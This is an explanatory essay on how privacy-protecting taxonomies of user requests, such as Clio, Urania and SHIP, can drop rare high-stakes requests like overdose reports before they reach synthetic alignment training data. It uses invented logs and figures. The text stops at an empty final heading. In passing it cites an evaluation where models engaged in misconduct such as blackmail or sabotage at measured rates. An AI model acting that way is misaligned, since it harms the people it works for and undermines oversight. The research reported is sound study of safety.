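# Do keyword taxonomies of user tasks preserve the rare requests that matter for safety?

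## Task categories, rare requests and synthetic alignment data

Companies that offer AI assistants log what people ask them, but staff mostly do not read these requests, for privacy and other reasons. Instead, software sorts the requests into categories, which staff study to learn how people use the product. A task taxonomy is a list or tree of these categories, often with a few keywords for each.

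The same categories can serve a second purpose. Developers train models partly on synthetic alignment data: examples that a model has written in order to teach the model in training to behave as intended. Somebody has to decide what those examples should be about, and a list of what users ask for is an obvious guide. The difficulty is the rare high-stakes request, a kind of request that makes up a tiny share of the log but where a bad answer could do serious harm. It can drop out when the log becomes a list, and again when the list becomes training data. (It is also possible that this does little damage, if the model has learned enough from other examples to cope.)

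### Why developers summarise the log

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's consumer plans carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, of which any team could read only a tiny fraction. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which presents the system Anthropic built to summarise conversations with its assistant, Claude, describes volume as one of four obstacles to studying such conversations and publishing the results. Another is privacy, because users share personal and business information. A third is the burden on human reviewers, who would face repetitive work and sometimes distressing material. The fourth is competition, which discourages companies from publishing what they find, though not from examining conversations, because usage data could reveal information about their customers to rivals.

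Privacy shapes the summaries most, because a summary can itself give somebody away. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that in such pipelines, one rare or distinctive record may affect a group's label, its keywords or a sentence in the final report. If only one person in the log asked about an unusual illness in a small village, a category for that request would almost identify them. Developers therefore often set a minimum number of requests or users that a category must have before it appears in the report. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a plain-language account of the company's system, explains the minimum by noting that topics few people raise might be specific to individuals. Some systems add differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would change little if any one person's record were absent, which designers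 usually achieve by adding noise. Both methods protect people by hiding uncommon requests, including rare emergencies.

Clio's categories range from broad headings, such as "Explain scientific concepts and conduct academic research", to narrower ones on topics such as cancer immunology, dream interpretation, crossword hints and disaster preparedness. Keyword summaries are shorter. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Google's *Urania* system, in which a model picks up to five keywords for a conversation from a set of about 200. Chatterji and colleagues place nearly 80% of ChatGPT use under three broad headings (Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing). They separate the first two by whether the answer is tailored to the user or would be the same for everyone. A message reporting that a child has just swallowed some tablets could go under either of these, and neither heading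 would mark it as an emergency.

An open category list is one that software discovers in the requests themselves, while a fixed list is written in advance by people or a model without looking at the log. OpenAI's ChatGPT research used fixed lists, and a language model sorted the messages so that no human saw them. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) find a weakness in each approach. Discovery can miss categories whose counts fall below the privacy threshold, while the quality of a fixed list depends on its writers' guesses. Either kind of list could therefore lack a category for overdoses, the open one because the log contains too few such requests and the fixed one because nobody thought to include it.

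### From a category to a training example

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, illustrate how categories can steer a writing model with the example of a collection of texts about cats. A model first draws up several category trees, one of which runs from "domestic" through "shorthair" to "British shorthair". The system then takes one entry from each of several trees, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast, and a model turns them into an instruction to write a haiku about a house cat on an adventure. A model writes the haiku, and another model call checks that it is a haiku and that the cat is a house cat.

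A model can generate alignment data in the same way. For example, if the category is "medicines", with the keywords dose, side effects and interactions, the writing model might produce a question from a user about whether a cold remedy is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. It then writes a careful answer, and the pair goes into the training set. The model in training learns from the pair, not from the log, so its training leaves out anything the category didn't lead the writing model to produce. Davidson and colleagues warn that their own trees have this problem, because a missing branch also removes everything that would have been generated from it.

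They also see rare cases as a reason to use synthetic data. A developer who relies on real data can harden a model against an unusual case only after the model has failed on it in use, while synthetic data lets the developer do so beforehand. But if the synthetic data follows categories taken from past use, it still partly depends on what has already happened, and happened often.

Categories can also be created without a log. In *DS²-Instruct* (2026), a model starts from a task description, generates a small set of keywords, and expands it with more basic and more advanced concepts before any training examples exist. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) covers practice tasks for AI systems that do office-style work and uses a taxonomy with six dimensions. One dimension records the relevant risks and the response the designers expect, so a category can include information about danger as well as topic.

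In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic generate requests from a statement of values. They give a model Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and a summary of the conduct that worries them. The model lists relevant principles, then types of request for each principle, then a scenario for each type, and writes a request from the scenario. A model drafts an answer, and a fresh copy rewrites it to fit the constitution more closely. In one example, a security specialist for an electricity grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The answer gives no figure and discusses who should decide and on what evidence.

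*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) uses a real log to create synthetic requests for testing, not training. The researchers found recurring themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app, turned them into question templates, and had a model fill the templates with details from patients' records. The model also discarded questions that a real user with the same record would be unlikely to ask. This is a sensible check on realism, but it could easily remove improbable emergencies too.

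Each of these systems carries out only part of the process that leads from a company's request log, through a category list, to alignment training. The parts can be combined fairly easily.

### Prevalence and stakes

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are of a given kind. Stakes are the harm that a bad answer to such a request would do. Official definitions of risk put likelihood and severity together. Under the EU's AI Act, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it is. The American standards institute's guidance, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), likewise treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Neither insists on multiplication, but a product is the simplest way to combine the two:

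expected harm = number of requests × share that get a bad answer × harm of one bad answer

The number of requests of each kind is its prevalence times the size of the log. If the model fails at the same rate on every kind of request, the failure rate cancels, and kinds can be compared by prevalence times stakes.

A hypothetical log holds 1,000,000 conversations in 200 categories. One category, medicines, has 50,000 of them. In 20 of those, someone reports that a person has just swallowed a dangerous dose. Such reports make up 0.002% of the log, or one conversation in 50,000, but one in 2,500 within the medicines category.

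Suppose that 1% of answers to every kind of request are bad. An ordinary bad answer does one unit of harm, such as wasting an hour, while a bad answer to an overdose report does 10,000 units because somebody may die. These figures, like the log, are invented.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Harm of one bad answer | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overdose reports | 20 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
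| Other medicine questions | 49,980 | 1 | about 500 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 1 | 9,500 |

The 20 overdose reports in a million conversations account for a sixth of the expected harm overall and four fifths of it within the medicines category. The model could plausibly do worse on overdoses than elsewhere, because it has rarely been trained on them. If it answered 10% of overdose reports badly and 1% of everything else, those 20 conversations would account for two thirds of the total expected harm.

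The result depends heavily on setting the harm of a bad overdose answer at 10,000 units. With equal failure rates, such answers account for 0.2% of the total harm if each counts as 100 units, and half if each counts as 50,000. This number can't be measured from logs because it is a judgement about how bad different outcomes are relative to each other. Someone who thinks a death should outweigh any number of wasted hours will reject the multiplication and care even more about the 20 conversations.

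With 20 reports and a 1% failure rate, about four in five logs of this size would contain no bad overdose answer, so a developer could look at one and see nothing wrong. Yet even a tiny share of messages on a large service can involve many people. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, one message in 50,000 would be more than 50,000 messages a day.

Real conversations provide some evidence that danger varies within a single topic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a language model grade the answers in the health conversations. Depending on the country and the kind of question, it graded 33–48% of conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition as high-risk, against 8–12% of those seeking general health information. The grade combines the likelihood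 of harm, its severity and whether the answer includes safeguards, so it is closer to expected harm than to stakes alone. The volunteers were also not a representative sample. Still, a developer who knew only that a conversation was about health would miss a severalfold difference in the share graded high-risk.

### Naming the case, training on it, handling it

A rare case such as an overdose raises three separate questions: whether the category list names it, whether the training data contains it, and whether the trained model handles it well. A yes to one does not answer the other two, so a developer cannot conclude from an overdose entry in the list that the model is ready for overdoses.

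In the invented log, the list's "medicines" entry covers the 20 overdose reports without naming them. Even if the list named them, the published summary might leave them out. Razeghi's system fixes the concept names in advance, but its summary includes only a limited number of concepts, favouring those with the largest totals after the system adds noise.

Training data can contain a case that no category list names. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took 300,000 user requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a model write only the answers, with a constitution among its instructions. A random sample of the same size from the invented log would include about six overdose reports, even if no list had a category for them. A category can also be on the list and still get no examples. If a developer's list has an entry for overdoses and the developer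 commissions 10,000 synthetic examples in proportion to the log, that entry would get a fifth of one example, which in practice probably means none.

Training a model on examples of the right behaviour does not guarantee that it will behave that way. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a temptation very like the one in their test, and misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. A model may also behave well without such examples, because it learns from an enormous body of text before any alignment training. It may well have learned from that text, for instance, that an overdose calls for emergency help at once.

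Very rare but serious requests may be lost when logs are summarized into categories and those categories are used to create training data. There are three views on how much this matters. The first is that the summary loses exactly what matters for safety. Tamkin and colleagues partly agree, calling Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". The second is that the loss is acceptable in exchange for privacy and that developers can repair it, as Chen and colleagues try to do by having a model propose categories that the threshold may have removed. The third is that training need not copy the deployment distribution (the mix of requests a model receives in use) because, as Kutasov and colleagues argue, nobody can list every situation in which a model might go wrong, and teaching it the reasons for good conduct may carry over to situations it never saw.

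Repairing a taxonomy depends on whether a model can predict what is missing. Overdose is easy to predict from a list that already includes dosage and side effects, but a danger that nobody has yet written about is much harder to predict. The case for teaching models the reasons behind good behavior rests so far on tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it will resort to blackmail or sabotage. Responding well to an overdose report also requires recognizing the emergency and knowing that waiting for symptoms can be fatal, and it is less obvious that good principles learned elsewhere would supply that.

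## How request logs are turned into keyword categories

An overdose report can get lost in different ways, depending on how the developer built the category list. Anthropic's Clio and Google's Urania build open lists, though by different methods, and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used fixed ones.

### Clio groups similar conversations

A Clio run begins with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can then have a model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 American elections, they did this to keep only conversations about US politics and voting.

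For each conversation, Clio then records several attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. A small model fills in those that require reading the conversation, such as the language and the user's overall request. It describes the request in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. The later steps use these short descriptions instead of the conversations.

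Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, where k is a number that analysts choose. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would show how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster. One estimate, which puts the cost of a full run on 100,000 conversations at about $49, assumes 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each.

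K-means assigns every request to a cluster, even if the request fits none of them well. An overdose report goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, which might be one for questions about side effects. Tamkin and colleagues also found that types of conversation blend into each other rather than forming separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

A larger model then names each cluster. It gets 50 random descriptions from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. The name can have at most ten words, and under the instructions, it should reflect most of the descriptions "rather than reflecting only one or two". So one overdose report among questions about side effects shouldn't affect the name, even if it is among the 50 descriptions sampled from inside the cluster.

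Clio next discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the descriptions of the remaining clusters and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include details that would identify a village of 100 people.

Nobody can take in a list of thousands of clusters, so Claude builds a tree on top of them. Clio sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. It then merges duplicates, files every cluster under one broader category, and renames the broader categories to suit what ended up in them. The process repeats at each level, and the number of categories shrinks by a constant factor:

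categories at one level ÷ categories at the level below = (n_top ÷ n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

n_base is the number of categories at the bottom level, n_top is the number at the top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 categories at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is the square root of 1/100, or 1/10, so the middle level has 100 categories.

Higher levels of the category tree keep less detail about each request. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, one person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Another asked for examples of everyday concepts that are real in one philosophical sense but not in another. The lowest level of the tree puts the first request under language model development and the second under deep questions about reality and life, but the top level puts both under "Explain concepts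 and solve problems across diverse fields".

Some parts of Clio do favour safety. Under the instructions for building the tree, names should be specific rather than vague, and categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". One facet is a concern score from 1 to 5. But the instructions seem designed more for misuse than for emergencies. The scale's examples include a chat about favourite books at 1, possible self-harm at 4 and explicit threats of violence at 5, and it isn't obvious what score a conversation with a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets would get. Even a high score might not help much if analysts look at cluster averages. If the 50,000 medicine conversations in the invented log formed one cluster, and the 20 overdose reports scored 5 and everything else scored 1, the average would be 1.0016.

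Anthropic also has a version of Clio with fewer privacy protections. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes a research version, which gives employees no access to raw conversations, and a separate version for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the safety runs skip both the minimum counts and the model's privacy check of the clusters. Anthropic can therefore see small clusters when it decides it has a good enough reason. However, conversations still have to form a cluster first, and a single overdose report would not form one.

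### Urania passes on only keywords

Clio's privacy depends partly on models obeying an instruction to leave out personal details. Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the model disobeyed, and built Urania around differential privacy. In its formal version, the guarantee compares two logs, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. If M is the whole procedure and E is any set of possible outputs, then

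Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance δ. (The guarantee is for single conversations. Somebody who has had fifty of them gets weaker protection.)

Urania starts much as Clio does. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and another model turns the summary into an embedding. The first model is instructed to ignore conversations that are not in English, which would exclude an overdose report in Portuguese at the first step. The model doesn't seem to follow this instruction strictly, since the published examples include a conversation that opens with Portuguese greetings.

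Urania clusters conversations with a private version of k-means that outputs only the cluster centres, with enough noise to hide the influence of any one conversation. Ordinary k-means also outputs which conversation went to which centre. After clustering, Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally and never publishes the assignments.

Urania next counts the conversations in each cluster, adds random noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a minimum. The probability of noise n is proportional to e^(−ε|n|). Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 for this step, which by this formula keeps the noise within three conversations in either direction about 97% of the time. The minimum therefore matters much more than the noise for a cluster of any size. An empty cluster could occasionally pass the check by chance. Urania then gives it random keywords, presumably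 because leaving it out would reveal that it was empty.

Urania samples conversations from each cluster that passes and has a model choose up to five keywords for each conversation from a predefined set. If no keyword fits, the model answers "NA" and the conversation adds nothing to the counts. Urania then counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

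The limit of five is there for privacy. One conversation can change up to five counts, so the noise on each has to be about five times as wide as it would be if the conversation could change only one. Urania also adds noise to keywords that the model never chose. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, ε for this step was 1. With 200 keywords, one would expect about two unused keywords to end up with counts of 20 or more. In a looser setting, with ε at 4, two or three unused keywords would reach 5. A keyword that came up in two or three conversations would be hard to tell apart from these.

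Finally, a model writes a topic name and a two-sentence description from the top keywords alone, so this step can't leak anything more about the conversations. The privacy losses from the earlier steps add up. In the strictest setting, ε is 2 for the clustering, 1 for the size check and 1 for the keyword counts, for a total of 4, not including the loss from building the keyword set. At an ε of 4, one record can still change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 55.

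The last model can use only the keywords it receives. In one test conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A simplified copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that words as specific as "Russian" may not have been in the keyword set.

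### Where the keywords come from

If "overdose" is not in the keyword set, the model can't choose it, no matter how many people report an overdose. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of building the set.

One method uses TF-IDF, an old text-search technique that scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document and uncommon in the rest. Urania adds noise to the counts behind these scores and selects three to five words from each conversation. It then applies partition selection, which counts how many conversations supplied each word, adds noise, and keeps the words whose totals exceed a threshold. A language model cuts the resulting list to about 200 words. Partition selection can remove the unusual words that TF-IDF favours, since it drops words that few conversations share.

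In another version, a language model proposes three to five keywords for each conversation. Partition selection leaves several thousand keywords, and a model again trims the set to about 200.

The threshold in partition selection follows from the privacy settings:

threshold = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) ÷ ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up

Here ε′ and δ′ are ε and δ divided by the maximum number of words that one conversation can contribute. If that maximum is five, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is 66. Even if all 20 overdose reports in the invented log contributed the word "overdose", the noise would have to add at least 47 for the word to be kept, and the chance of that is about one in 22,000. A word from 100 conversations would almost certainly be kept. The result is very sensitive to ε. If ε were 5, the threshold would be 15 and "overdose" would very probably be kept.

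"Overdose" could then be dropped when the model trims the list from several thousand words to about 200. The instructions are to favour, if necessary, "the most commonly occurring, diverse, and representative words". Diversity might be a reason to keep "overdose", but the other two criteria count against it.

A third version uses WildChat instead of the private log. It picks an initial set of words by TF-IDF, then shows a model more WildChat conversations in batches. The model adds and removes words until the set stabilizes or reaches the desired size. Whether the set covers overdoses therefore depends on whether they appear in WildChat and whether the model includes a word for them, not on how rare they are in the developer's own log.

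The fourth is a hybrid. A model sees the public set along with some private conversations, and suggests new keywords only when the existing ones are not enough. The suggestions go through partition selection. Liu and colleagues propose this because people may discuss different things in the private log than in the public one. A topic that is new and common in the private log can therefore get in, while one that is new and rare probably can't. (They give the figure of about 200 keywords only for the two versions that draw entirely on the private log.)

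A developer could also add "overdose" to the set by hand. This wouldn't reduce privacy, because the decision wouldn't depend on anybody's conversations. But the word would still need to come up often enough within a single cluster to be among the top keywords after noise is added.

### OpenAI's fixed list

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. After a program removed personal details, the model read the message along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. The model then assigned one of 24 labels, which the researchers combined into seven groups.

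| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Writing | Editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
| Practical Guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Technical Help | Calculation; data analysis; programming |
| Multimedia | Creating an image; analysing an image; other media |
| Seeking Information | Specific information; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
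| Self-Expression | Greetings and chitchat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play |
| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

Two of the labels are for messages that don't fit elsewhere. The GitHub user cipherself (2025) copied the study's instructions for using them in *openai-classifier-prompts*. "Unclear" is for messages where the model can't tell what the user wants, and "other" is for clear requests that match nothing on the list, which according to the instructions "should be pretty rare". A model that follows these instructions will tend to put an unusual request into the nearest ordinary category. The published group then combines "other" requests and questions about the model, such as who made ChatGPT, into one total.

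The model would probably put an overdose report under health, fitness, beauty or self-care rather than "other". The examples it is given for that category include how to do one's eyebrows and a skincare routine for oily skin. It might well put a message about wanting to die under relationships and personal reflection, along with a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary.

None of the 24 categories records risk, and neither do the study's other labels. Those labels cover whether a message is for work, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, how satisfied the user seems, and which of 332 work activities the message matches in O*NET, an American survey of occupations. Leaving out risk is hardly a failing in a study of ChatGPT's economic value, but it would be one if a developer used the list as a guide to what a model needs to learn about safety.

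Chatterji and colleagues also excluded from the sample users who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. They had good reasons, mostly to do with privacy and consistency, but a frightened teenager could easily be in one of these groups, and people who have tried to misuse the system are especially likely to have been banned. The study also puts broad types of work activity with fewer than 100 users into a group labelled "Suppressed".

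### What each kind of list can find

With a fixed list, the model classifies each message separately. If the list had an entry for suspected poisoning, the model could pick out a single report among a million messages, although with something this rare, false matches could outnumber real cases. Clustering forms a category only when there are enough similar conversations, so a single report wouldn't get one. A fixed list therefore has a clear advantage for dangers that somebody can name in advance, at least until the researchers remove categories that fall below a minimum count.

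An open list is better for dangers that nobody expected. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a coordinated network, which they removed. A model sorting messages into OpenAI's categories would probably have labelled each request as an ordinary kind of writing or creative help. The abuse was visible only because Clio grouped similar conversations, and these formed a cluster because there were many of them. Both kinds of list would miss an unexpected danger that is also rare.

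Fixed lists make it easier to compare periods. Because the writing category meant the same thing throughout, Chatterji and colleagues could report that it fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Categories in an open list may be defined differently each time, so one could appear to shrink because the algorithm moved some of its conversations to a similar category.

In practice, the systems mix fixed labels with discovered clusters. Clio scores the clusters it discovers on a fixed scale of concern. Urania discovers its clusters but describes them in a fixed vocabulary, so an overdose category may not appear if either the cluster or a suitable keyword is missing. SHIP, a newer method in which a model proposes categories that the privacy threshold may have removed, combines fixed labels and discovered clusters deliberately.

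### What developers use the categories for

Most published uses are research into how people use AI. After the first Clio paper, Anthropic applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude. In November 2026 Google published a study based on Urania, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation...*, by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026). They analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used the image models in Google's Gemini app, without looking at any user's images or prompts. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for the study's statistics, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. This limit is far stricter than those used in the original tests of Urania.

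The researchers took five broad categories from a taxonomy generated by Urania: marketing, education, product images, architecture, and recreation. They removed conversations that were too vague to classify and those the model had marked "none of the above". Within recreation, they read the cluster titles and summaries and kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. After they dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, about 830 clusters remained, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing".

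These choices make sense for Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who wanted clear examples of known uses, but each choice removes unusual requests, and the researchers made most of them for reasons other than privacy. Urania also rated the conversations on 21 yes-or-no features, including whether the user wanted to change the lighting, the background or somebody's clothes. None of the features the study reports is about harm. The clothing feature would presumably group an attempt to undress a real person in a photograph with harmless requests, such as changing the color of a shirt.

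Urania also analyzes only text. The researchers note that if a user uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this", the system could infer little about what the user wanted.

Anthropic has also used Clio for safety work. After releasing a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio to look for unforeseen problems and used the findings to refine its safeguards. It also compared Clio's concern scores with the output of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The two agreed fairly well across clusters (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements revealed classifier errors, such as often missing translations of sexually explicit text and often flagging harmless statistics about Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

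Of these sources, Tamkin and colleagues come closest to linking categories with training. They write that such findings can help to improve the classifiers, which might involve training them on new examples, but they don't describe doing so. They also stated in 2024 that Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default, but this doesn't cover what the company might do with a list of categories. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, but they don't connect their categories with training. Neither do Liu and colleagues or Tucker-Ray and colleagues.

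## How minimum counts and clustering drop rare requests

A system that derives its categories from a log can lose the 20 overdose reports when it forms clusters, discards small clusters, adds noise to the counts, or picks keywords to describe what remains. Most of these steps exist to protect privacy, but clustering would lose some rare requests even if privacy were not a concern.

### Too few for a cluster

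K-means, the algorithm that Clio uses to group conversations, tries to keep the total squared distance between conversations and the centres of their clusters small. It has a fixed number of centres, so a small group gets its own only if that reduces the total more than using the centre elsewhere. If a cluster splits into groups of a and b conversations, and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart, the total falls by

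(a × b) ÷ (a + b) × d²

A sample of 100,000 conversations from the invented log would contain about two overdose reports. If each cluster holds 100 conversations, separating these two from the other 98 in their cluster reduces the total by 1.96 × d², while cutting an ordinary cluster in half reduces it by 25 × d². For the overdose reports to be the better use of a centre, they would have to be about 3.6 times as far from their neighbours as the two halves of the ordinary cluster are from each other. If the cluster had 20 overdose reports in it, 1.25 times as far would be enough. (K-means doesn't always find the best arrangement, so this is only a rough guide.)

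Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may group rare, outlier topics badly. Analysts can ask for more, smaller clusters, but the minimum count removes clusters that are too small.

### Minimum counts

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with Clio, which it has renamed "Anthropic Insights". According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the final categories and their sizes. At the rate in the invented log, 250,000 conversations would include about five overdose reports, below the minimum of 50 in Google's study of image requests.

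A topic can also disappear when it has enough conversations to meet the minimum. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that differences in how Claude words its descriptions can split one topic across several clusters. Suppose a sample had 60 overdose reports, and Claude described 35 as accidents involving children and 25 as adults taking too many painkillers. With a minimum of 50, both clusters would be dropped, although together they would have passed. Anthropic merges some of the clusters that are too small, so the reports might survive in a mixed cluster whose name doesn't mention overdoses. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different clusters, so whether a topic near the minimum appears depends partly on chance.

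Anthropic estimates that about one in ten Claude.ai conversations covers several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If a parent asks for help with a work email and then mentions that a toddler has swallowed some tablets, the conversation might count only as email writing.

### A threshold with noise

A fixed minimum doesn't provide differential privacy. One extra person can move a category from just below the minimum to just above it, and somebody who already knew about the others could work out that this person was in the log. SHIP, the Google system from October 2026, therefore adds random noise to each count before comparing it with a threshold. Chen and colleagues derive the threshold from the privacy guarantee:

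threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ = 1 ÷ √(2ρ)

The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The privacy budget for the step is ρ, and a smaller ρ means more privacy and more noise. The guarantee may fail with a small probability δ. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the noise exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) standard deviations with probability δ.

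The 1 in the formula represents one person's conversation. If a category contains only one conversation, listing the category in the results would reveal that conversation. The threshold is set so that a count of one exceeds it with probability δ after noise is added.

Suppose σ is 10.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.0045, and δ is one in ten million. Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is then about 5.2, so the threshold is 1 + 10.5 × 5.2, or about 56. The threshold is meant to hide any one person, but it also hides the 20 people in the overdose category nearly every time. That category passes only if the noise adds about 36, or 3.4 standard deviations, which happens between three and four times in 10,000.

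SHIP usually has several lists to build. Analysts might want to sort the same conversations by topic, by what the user wants, by any constraints on the answer and by how the assistant responded, with three levels of detail for each. Chen and colleagues call these four ways of sorting attributes, and they divide the privacy budget equally among all the combinations of attribute and level. With k combinations, σ grows by a factor of √k. Each step also gets a smaller δ, which raises the threshold a little more. If the figures above are for a single list with a single level, splitting the same budget has this effect:

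| Attributes | Levels | σ | Threshold | Chance that a count of 20 passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 56 | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 18.2 | 99 | 7 in a million |
| 4 | 3 | 36.4 | 206 | 1.5 in 10 million |

The number of categories within a level makes no difference, because each conversation belongs to only one of them.

Chen and colleagues tested on a 2% sample of WildChat, or about 17,000 conversations. Sampling adds some privacy because nobody can be sure that a particular person's conversation was included, so they could use less noise. With four attributes, three levels and their strictest setting (an ε of 1), the threshold comes to roughly 30 conversations. A category therefore had to make up about one in 550 conversations to have an even chance of discovery, whereas overdose reports make up one in 50,000 in the invented log.

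The threshold applies to the number of reports, not their share of the log. At the same rate of overdoses, four million conversations would include 80 reports, and the category would pass the threshold of 56 in 99 samples out of 100. At Clio's estimated cost of $49 per 100,000 conversations, processing four million would cost about $2,000. A developer with billions of messages could therefore take a large enough sample for overdoses to pass the threshold, although rarer dangers would still fall below it.

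### Only the most frequent keywords

A larger sample helps less with the next step, in which Urania describes each cluster using only its most frequent keywords. Suppose the 20 overdose reports are in a cluster of 150 conversations about medicines, and a model chooses the keyword "overdose" for all 20. "Overdose" has a count of 20, while "side effects" might have 90 and "dosage" 40. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise would put "overdose" ahead of "dosage" only about 3% of the time.

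With ten times as many conversations in the same clusters, the counts would be about 200 and 400. The noise would matter even less, so "overdose" would almost never outnumber "dosage". A longer keyword list would help, as would a cluster in which overdoses make up a larger share of the conversations.

### How many topics Urania lost

Liu and colleagues measured the combined effect of Urania's steps by running Urania and their simplified copy of Clio on the same public collection of chatbot conversations. They then used a topic-finding program on both sets of summaries to measure coverage, the share of topics in the Clio copy's summaries that also appeared in Urania's.

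| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topic coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No noise | No noise | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

Even without noise, Urania missed about 9% of the topics, perhaps because it writes its summaries from keywords alone. Lowering ε for clustering from 10 to 8 cut the number of summaries by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but cut coverage by 36%. At the strictest setting, about 300 clusters remained.

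Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private version of k-means. With a smaller privacy budget, it produces fewer usable centres and places many of them so far from the real conversations that some have no conversations assigned to them. They suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes certain types of conversation, but say their evaluation can't determine which topics are affected. A developer who planned training data from such a list would therefore know that most topics were missing, but not whether overdoses were among them.

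With ε at 8 and 4, coverage also varied with how Liu and colleagues built the keyword set, from 0.446 to 0.589. It was best when a language model suggested words for each private conversation.

These figures probably understate the loss of rare requests. Clusters in the simplified copy of Clio averaged about 150 conversations, so a group of 20 would often have had no summary there. If Urania also left that group out, coverage would not fall.

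Other measures barely showed the losses. Liu and colleagues gave a model individual conversations with both summaries, and it chose the private summary in 62–70% of comparisons, including 64% at the strictest setting, where coverage was 0.078. Urania's summaries were also closest in meaning to their nearest non-private counterparts at that setting. But the similarity measure covers only the summaries Urania produced, and the comparisons used randomly chosen conversations, few of which would be about anything rare.

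The preference is weak evidence of quality. One conversation was about extracting the last character of a file and converting it to another number format. The simplified Clio put it under "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", and Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Liu and colleagues think judges may like such broad labels because they seem comprehensive, and people might notice the loss of detail more. When a model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

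### What Clio's 94% measures

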